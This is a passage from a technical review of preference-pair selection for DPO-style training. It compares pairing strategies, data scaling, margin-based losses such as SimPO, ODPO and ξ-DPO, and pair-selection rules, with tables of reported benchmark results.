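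| Reasoning, GSM8K | Fewer middle-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General, UltraFeedback | Fewer responses in the middle and upper range | More responses around the 30th, 50th or 85th percentile |

The safety results match the advice. The reasoning results are harder to interpret, because accuracy rose when the model produced fewer middle-scoring solutions. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model was already strong. Its solutions had reward scores around 25, while the wrong solutions in the test averaged about 15, so adding more high-scoring solutions left fewer between the two groups being compared. This explanation is reasonable, but a developer would have needed the test scores to predict the rise in accuracy.

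The reasoning test also left out the hardest cases. The Skywork model often scored wrong solutions above correct ones, so the team kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher.

In all three tasks, sampling more of the highest-scoring responses lowered accuracy. This could be due to the share of responses that fall between the important ones, as the theory predicts. But with only four candidates, a model that nearly always answers well also produces pairs with little contrast, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The Olmo 3 developers had a similar problem with DPO data when all their source models were strong. Margins matter most when there are few pairs, so changing the sampled responses may help less with more than 512 pairs.

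### Why trained policies may need a different balance

None of these tests involved training a language model on the pairs, and Pukdee and colleagues leave open how such models would be affected. A language model has to write a good response rather than rank whatever responses it is given, so it may lose little if its training data never show which of two poor responses is better. Higher-quality chosen responses may also help it directly, because DPO makes them more probable relative to the rejected ones. In the theory of reward learning, a higher-quality chosen response helps only through the comparisons it allows.

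This may be why Xiao and colleagues found that trained models generally kept improving up to N = 200 when the rejected response was the worst of five. A reward model supplied tens of thousands of labels in that experiment, a situation in which the budget rule favours a small N. The findings are compatible because Xiao and colleagues used the same prompts at every N. They showed that more candidates can help when M is fixed, but not that candidates are a better use of computation than new prompts.

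A developer could test this directly by comparing 10,000 prompts at N = 30 with 60,000 prompts at N = 5, which requires only 300,000 responses for each setting. One training pass would take about six times as long with 60,000 prompts, because there would be six times as many pairs. That difference hardly matters for a reward model with one trainable layer, but training accounts for a large part of the compute used in DPO.

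Connectivity may also help explain why best-versus-worst pairing stopped working for Xiao and colleagues at large N. In the example with four responses, best-versus-worst pairs at N = 20 almost never compare A with B, and rarely compare A with C. A language model needs such comparisons to learn what separates an excellent answer from an ordinary one. These comparisons remain common when the rejected response is random or only moderately bad. Xiao and colleagues didn't measure connectivity, so this explanation is untested.

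### How trained models respond to more pairs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) published an early curve of performance against M in *CodeDPO*. They sampled 15 programs for each programming problem and built about 114,000 pairs that favoured correct or fast programs, with each pair from a different problem. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on different shares of the data. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved on two programming tests.

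| Share of the pairs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 57.4% |
| 25% | 32.9% | 55.1% |
| 50% | 36.6% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 41.5% | 60.7% |
| 100% | 42.1% | 61.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains gradually level off, but only the last step supports this. The final quarter of the data brought one more correct solution on HumanEval's 164 problems. The first quarter also brought little benefit, and the MBPP score fell. Their loss included a supervised term on the chosen programs, so the curve doesn't show the effect of DPO alone.

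*Olmo 3* reports a newer curve for pairs that all come from the same two models. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until M reached about 75,000 to 100,000, after which more pairs either did not help or lowered the scores. Scores on the mathematics test AIME 2024 were still rising at the point where the other two began to fall. The best M therefore depends on the task, so a developer who wants a general model has to compromise.

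Response length may be part of the reason. Before filtering, the chosen responses were often much longer than the rejected ones, by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. The Olmo developers observed that AIME scores rise with response length. Training on more pairs may have kept making the model's responses longer, which would help in mathematics but not on every task.

Once adding more pairs of one kind brings little improvement, adding a different kind may help more. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, training on pairs from two fixed models gave an average score of 57.6 across nine benchmarks, and training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 gave 57.4. Training on both kinds gave 60.4. About two thirds of the gain over the fixed-model pairs came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, so the benefit may be less broad than the average suggests.

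Repeating the same pairs is a poor substitute for adding new ones. In a *Tulu 3* experiment, one pass over UltraFeedback with a length-normalised form of DPO raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes with the same settings lowered it to 53.4. Three passes with one fifth of the learning rate gave 56.1. Too many large updates can evidently make a model worse, so some of the decline at large M in other studies may come from the amount of training rather than from the extra pairs.

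### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

A developer can reach the same M by using one pair for each of many prompts or several pairs for each of a few prompts. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) describes this trade-off for a fixed amount of human annotation. A wider range of prompts may help a model generalise, while more responses to each prompt may help it learn finer distinctions.

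In the *Tulu 3* experiments, recombining UltraFeedback answers into more pairs brought no gain. This seems to favour new prompts, but the extra pairs required no new labels because GPT-4 had already rated all four answers to each prompt. The result therefore doesn't show how a developer should use an additional label.

The sonnet experiment in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* added new responses as it added pairs, but 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no gain. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, wrote ten continuations for each sonnet's opening lines, and Shakespeare's own text was always the chosen response. Using one rejected continuation per sonnet gave 65 pairs, and using five gave 325. The researchers scored new continuations by their overlap with the originals. Even with 65 pairs, the score rose by only 0.28 points, about as much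 as results typically varied between random seeds.

Each chosen text appeared five times in the 325 pairs, and a pass over them took five times as many updates. Either the repetition or the extra updates could have caused the failure, so the experiment is weak evidence against using several pairs per prompt in general. Khaki and colleagues got better scores on helpfulness prompts by forming pairs from 16 candidates and keeping every pair with a wide enough margin. Extra pairs may be more useful when they add new chosen responses and a developer selects them for contrast.

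New prompts don't always help. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, adding pairs for mathematics and programming prompts written around invented personas improved neither skill and slightly lowered the average score. Still, a developer who has more relevant prompts should probably use them before making more pairs from old ones. When no suitable prompts remain, sampling more candidates is one of the few ways to improve the data.

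## Whether the findings carry over to other training methods

Nearly all the evidence on choosing preference pairs comes from DPO. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step, however far apart the two responses' scores are. Other losses weight pairs differently, so the best pairs for DPO may not be the best for them. The few direct comparisons suggest that better pairs help under other losses too, though by very different amounts. For losses other than DPO, there is almost no evidence on whether a less extreme rejected response helps at large N.

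### Losses with a target margin

Many variants of DPO subtract a target from the margin inside the loss. A pair's weight in the update is then $\sigma(\text{target} - \text{margin})$, so a higher target keeps the model learning from the pair for longer. They differ mainly in how they set the target.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, took it from the scores. Their loss, ODPO, is

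$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta - \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha f\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is a score from a person or a reward model, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0$, ODPO is the same as DPO. In one test, GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, and the reward each model gained was compared with how far it had moved from its starting point. ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs between the two with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and two thirds of them with 7,500. The scores that DPO discards can therefore be useful in training, at least for a small model with an accurate score.

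SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues proposed, has one fixed target $\gamma$ for all pairs. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta (a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Because SimPO has no reference model, the margin is usually not zero at the first step. A pair starts with a low weight if the model already assigns the chosen response a much higher probability per token than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. They found that raising $\gamma$ improved the model's answers at first and then made them worse.

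Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair $i$ its own target $\gamma_i$. Their method, γ-PO, works with either DPO's margin or SimPO's. For pairs with margins $m_i$, it chooses the targets that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m_i - \gamma_i)\big] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

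where $p_0$ is the uniform distribution. (The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, but the explanation in the paper requires a plus.) The first term favours lower targets, especially for pairs with narrow margins. The second keeps the targets from becoming too unequal, and $\tau$ sets its strength. Wide pairs end up with higher targets than narrow ones. "Wide" here refers to the margin of the model in training, although the paper illustrates the idea with scores for the quality of two answers.

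Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, use a ratio of the same two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\xi - \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}\right)^2\right]$$

The ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta$ cancels out. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair has almost no effect once its ratio exceeds the target $\xi$. Fan and colleagues set $\xi$ from the ratios in the dataset before training. They use the 95th percentile for pairs built with a strong reward model and the 99.9th for pairs built with a weaker one.

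To see how differently these losses treat wide and narrow pairs, suppose that a wide pair has a reward margin of 4 and a narrow pair has a margin of 0.2. The chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.6 per token in both pairs. The rejected response averages −1.4 in the wide pair and −0.7 in the narrow pair. The table gives the weights at the first step, which are comparable only within a row.

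| Loss and settings | Narrow pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ODPO, with a target of half the reward margin | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| SimPO with γ-PO, targets averaging 1, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ξ-DPO, $\xi = 0.35$ | 0.27 below target | already past target |

Only ODPO gives the wide pair more weight than the narrow one. γ-PO raises the wide pair's target from 1 to 1.28 and lowers the narrow pair's to 0.72, but this only partly offsets the extra weight SimPO gives the narrow pair. This pattern depends on the pair with the wider reward margin also having the wider probability gap, which may not be the case, since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reward margins and implicit margins.

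These differences could matter when pairs come from large samples. ODPO would train hardest and longest against the worst of 200 responses. SimPO and ξ-DPO would soon stop training against that response if it contained many improbable tokens, but would continue for longer if it was a fluent answer to the wrong question.

### How other losses respond to better pairs

The broadest evidence on transfer comes from results that Fan and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model was trained on two sets of pairs, each pair made up of the best and worst of five candidate responses. The sets differed mainly in the reward model, which was PairRM for one and the stronger ArmoRM for the other. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 24.0% before this training.

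| Loss | PairRM pairs | ArmoRM pairs | Gain from better pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 11.8 |
| DPO | 40.2% | 51.9% | 11.7 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1% | 57.5% | 10.4 |
| CPO | 29.6% | 36.5% | 6.9 |
| ORPO | 31.6% | 36.5% | 4.9 |
| IPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 4.7 |
| KTO | 38.3% | 41.4% | 3.1 |

CPO and ORPO add a supervised term on the chosen response. IPO pulls every margin towards the same fixed value, and KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

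All seven losses did better with the stronger reward model's pairs, so an improvement found with DPO is likely to help the others too. The size of the gain doesn't carry over as well. It was almost four times as large for DPO as for KTO, though uneven tuning could account for some of that difference. The comparison covers only one kind of improvement, a better reward model at N = 5.

The only direct evidence at large N is one SimPO run by Xiao and colleagues, on best-versus-worst pairs from 400 candidates. Its length-controlled win rate was 44.6%, 9.1 points below the 53.7% that Meng and colleagues reported at N = 5. The equivalent fall for DPO is 6.2 points, so the problem with extreme pairs doesn't seem to be specific to DPO.

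But the runs at the two values of N come from different teams, and implementation alone can make a large difference. Four teams report win rates for DPO on this model with best-versus-worst pairs at N = 5 and ArmoRM scores: 45.2% (Xiao and colleagues), 46.8% (Sun and colleagues), 48.2% (Meng and colleagues) and 51.9% (Fan and colleagues). SimPO's fall is larger than this 6.7-point spread, so some of it is probably real. The fall was much smaller on two other measures, at 3.6 points in the raw win rate and 1.7 on Arena-Hard.

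Comparing the two losses within each team's runs removes some of the difference in implementation. SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points in Meng and colleagues' runs and by 2.6 points in Xiao and colleagues', so there is no sign that SimPO was more robust to extreme pairs than DPO. We can't tell from this comparison whether using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean would have restored SimPO's performance, as it did for DPO.

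Learning from weak pairs also worked with SimPO. Geng and colleagues used SimPO to train their Tulu model on the Qwen pairs that had given the best results with DPO. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 62.4 with SimPO, compared with 63.4 with DPO. Most of the one-point difference came from AlpacaEval 2, where the SimPO model scored 28.4 and the DPO model 36.1. The SimPO model scored higher on four of the other benchmarks, including both programming benchmarks.

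This is good evidence that a model can learn from two weak responses without a reference model. However, SimPO is only modestly different from the method in the original experiment, because Geng and colleagues' version of DPO also divides log-probabilities by length. They tuned SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the learning rate and the number of pairs, so it isn't clear how well the result would hold with default settings.

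### The best settings depend on the pairs

Comparing two kinds of pairs at one setting can be misleading, even with a single loss. Fan and colleagues reproduce win rates from an earlier method, β-DPO, for models trained on pairs with small or large gaps:

| Pairs | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| Large gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the large-gap pairs look almost useless, but at $\beta = 0.5$ they do nearly as well as the small-gap pairs. A higher $\beta$ than the 0.01 that Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct might therefore remove some of the harm they found from the most extreme pairs. Testing this would require tuning $\beta$ separately for each pairing.

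Fan and colleagues ran a similar test of SimPO's target on Pythia-2.8B. With small-gap pairs, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. With large-gap pairs, the same change made almost no difference (31.5% and 30.2%). They conclude that the right target depends on the gaps in the data, but they also used a $\beta$ of 2 for small-gap pairs and 10 for large-gap pairs. At $\gamma = 6$, the target requires chosen tokens to be about 20 times as probable as rejected ones on average when $\beta$ is 2, but only 1.8 times when $\beta$ is 10. The difference in $\beta$ alone could explain the 3.2% win rate.

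Adapting the target to the data seems to help. ξ-DPO's win rate was 1.9 points higher than SimPO's with ArmoRM pairs and 3.3 points higher with PairRM pairs. γ-PO raised the SimPO result for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.1% to 39.0%, although the raw win rate rose by only one point.

Fan and colleagues also found that a badly designed target can do a lot of damage. When they removed LeakyReLU, so that the loss pulled pairs back after they had passed the target, ξ-DPO's win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, which is lower than before training. IPO also pulls margins back to a fixed value and still reached 40.6%, so the pull alone may not explain such a large drop.

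### A good selector can build poor pairs

Developers often judge a scoring rule by how well it picks the best of several responses. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that a rule that does this well can still build poor training pairs. This is because a scoring rule can affect DPO only through the pairs it produces.

Suppose one rule ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both put A first, so they are equally good for choosing one answer to show a user. But under best-versus-worst pairing, the model learns to prefer A to C with the first rule and A to B with the second.

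Cieślak and Łubiński also proved a limit on how much this can matter. If two training sets of the same size share a proportion $o$ of their pairs, and no pair's gradient is longer than $G$, then

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_1 - \nabla \mathcal{L}_2\| \le 2G(1 - o)$$

Two rules that build nearly the same pairs therefore give nearly the same update at any given point in training. When the pairs overlap little, the bound is almost uninformative. The argument also applies to SimPO, γ-PO and ξ-DPO, which don't use the scores either, but not to ODPO, where two rules can produce identical pairs with different targets.

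Their main experiment used a simplified engine-design task in which a design had to be feasible and have the right mass. A critic scored each design on both requirements. They changed only how they combined the two scores, keeping the same starting model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters), critic, candidates, number of pairs (4,000) and training method. One rule, the hard gate, treated feasibility as pass or fail and then ranked designs by mass. The others added the mass score to a weighted feasibility score.

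Each contrast in the table is the average advantage of the chosen design over the rejected one. The last column shows how often a design was on target when the same selector picked it from 16 attempts. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Rule for building pairs | Contrast in feasibility | Contrast in mass | Single designs on target | Picked designs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
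| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| Feasibility weight 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Feasibility weight 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Feasibility weight 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% | 77.0% |

The weight of 0.005 was best at picking a single design on a validation set. When Cieślak and Łubiński used it to choose among 16 designs from trained models, it captured 88% of the possible gain over a random choice, close to the hard gate's 92%. Yet a model trained on its pairs was almost 19 points behind one trained on the hard gate's pairs in the last column, probably because its chosen and rejected designs hardly differed in feasibility, so the model learned little about it. The weight of 0.1 gave pairs that differed clearly on both requirements, and training on them matched the hard gate's result, although the two sets shared only 15% of their pairs.

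This suggests choosing a rule by the contrast in its pairs, but that advice failed a stricter test. Cieślak and Łubiński fixed a method for choosing the weight in advance and applied it to three model families on a different task, designing software to process heart recordings on small devices. Their method did 34 points worse than the hard gate for Llama and 19 points worse for Phi, but 12 points better for Gemma, where every rule gave poor results. Only the Phi result is clear given the variation between training runs. Rules that shared at least 80% of their pairs with the hard gate finished within one point of it.

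On school mathematics problems, by contrast, the hard gate and a simple sum of the scores built pairs with nearly the same information, and the models trained on them solved 64.2% and 64.7% of the problems respectively. The risk that a good selector builds poor pairs is therefore worth checking for, but it doesn't arise on every task.

The risk is greatest for pairing methods that use the lowest-ranked responses. Best-of-N tests don't measure whether a reward model ranks poor responses sensibly, but best-versus-worst pairing takes half of its training text from the bottom of the ranking. A developer should read a sample of the rejected responses before training, especially if N is large.

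### Choosing pairs by their effect on a user's goal

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, choose pairs by estimating how much a DPO update on each would help. They study personalised writing, where the aim is to write like a particular user. Let $q(y)$ be the utility of a response $y$, such as its similarity to the user's own text, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. For a pair with implicit reward margin $z$, the DPO update is $d = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g_w - g_l)$.

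If the model is still close to the one that wrote the candidates, $q_w g_w + q_l g_l$ gives a rough estimate of the direction that raises expected utility. Jin and colleagues then assume that the two gradients are at right angles and have the same squared length $C$. The alignment between the two directions becomes

$$(q_w g_w + q_l g_l) \cdot d \approx C \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(q_w - q_l)$$

The rule picks the pair for which $\sigma(-z)(q_w - q_l)$ is largest, where the margin $z$ comes from an earlier or separate model. When all margins are zero, this is best-versus-worst pairing with utility as the score. Otherwise, the rule may pick a pair the model hasn't learned yet over one with a larger utility gap. For example, a pair with a utility gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0 scores 0.10, while a pair with a gap of 0.3 and a margin of 2 scores 0.04.

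The theoretical guarantee is weak. A small enough step in direction $d$ can't lower expected utility if $d$ is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. But the rule compares $d$ only with an estimate of that gradient from the same two responses, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that picking those responses from a pool biases the estimate. The assumption of equal gradient lengths is also doubtful when one response is much longer than the other, because $g$ is a sum over tokens.

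They tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with ten candidates per prompt. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the user's own text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The "simple DPO" column is for pairs with the user's text as the preferred response and a random response from the base model as the rejected one. The "implicit reward" column is for pairs made from the candidates with the highest and lowest implicit rewards.

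| Task | SFT | Simple DPO | Implicit reward | Widest utility gap | Gradient-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 36.7 | 24.9 | 41.7 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Product reviews | 44.1 | 32.7 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| News headlines | 22.4 | 16.4 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| Book reviews | 30.8 | 33.2 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 38.6 |

Pairing the candidates with the highest and lowest utility produced nearly all of the improvement. Taking the margin into account added 1.3 points for headlines and at most 0.3 on the other tasks. These results therefore support best-versus-worst pairing at N = 10 more than they support gradient alignment.

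The comparison also favours both utility-based rules, because Jin and colleagues used ROUGE both to select the training pairs and to test the models. METEOR, a different measure of overlap with the user's text, gives some independent support. By that measure, the gradient-aligned model scored highest on three tasks but below simple DPO on book reviews.

### Untested methods, models and tasks

The results in this section come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the chat results rely on AlpacaEval 2. A model can achieve a high win rate on such a benchmark while losing other abilities, as Oh and colleagues found in online DPO. Geng and colleagues did not test multilingual or scientific writing, and they leave open whether their findings on learning from weak pairs extend to other training algorithms, larger models and new tasks. Jin and colleagues compared DPO with IPO,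 CPO, KTO and ORPO in an early experiment, but tried their selection rule only with DPO.

The most useful missing experiment would repeat Xiao and colleagues' comparison with other losses. A developer could take their 400 candidates per prompt, fix the chosen response, and use as the rejected response either the worst candidate, a candidate two standard deviations below the mean, or an average one. Training on each set with SimPO and ODPO, with settings tuned separately, would take only a few dozen runs. If the worst candidate does harm because training pushes too hard against broken responses, it should do more harm under ODPO than under DPO. If it does harm because the training signal fades too early, ODPO's larger targets should reduce the harm.
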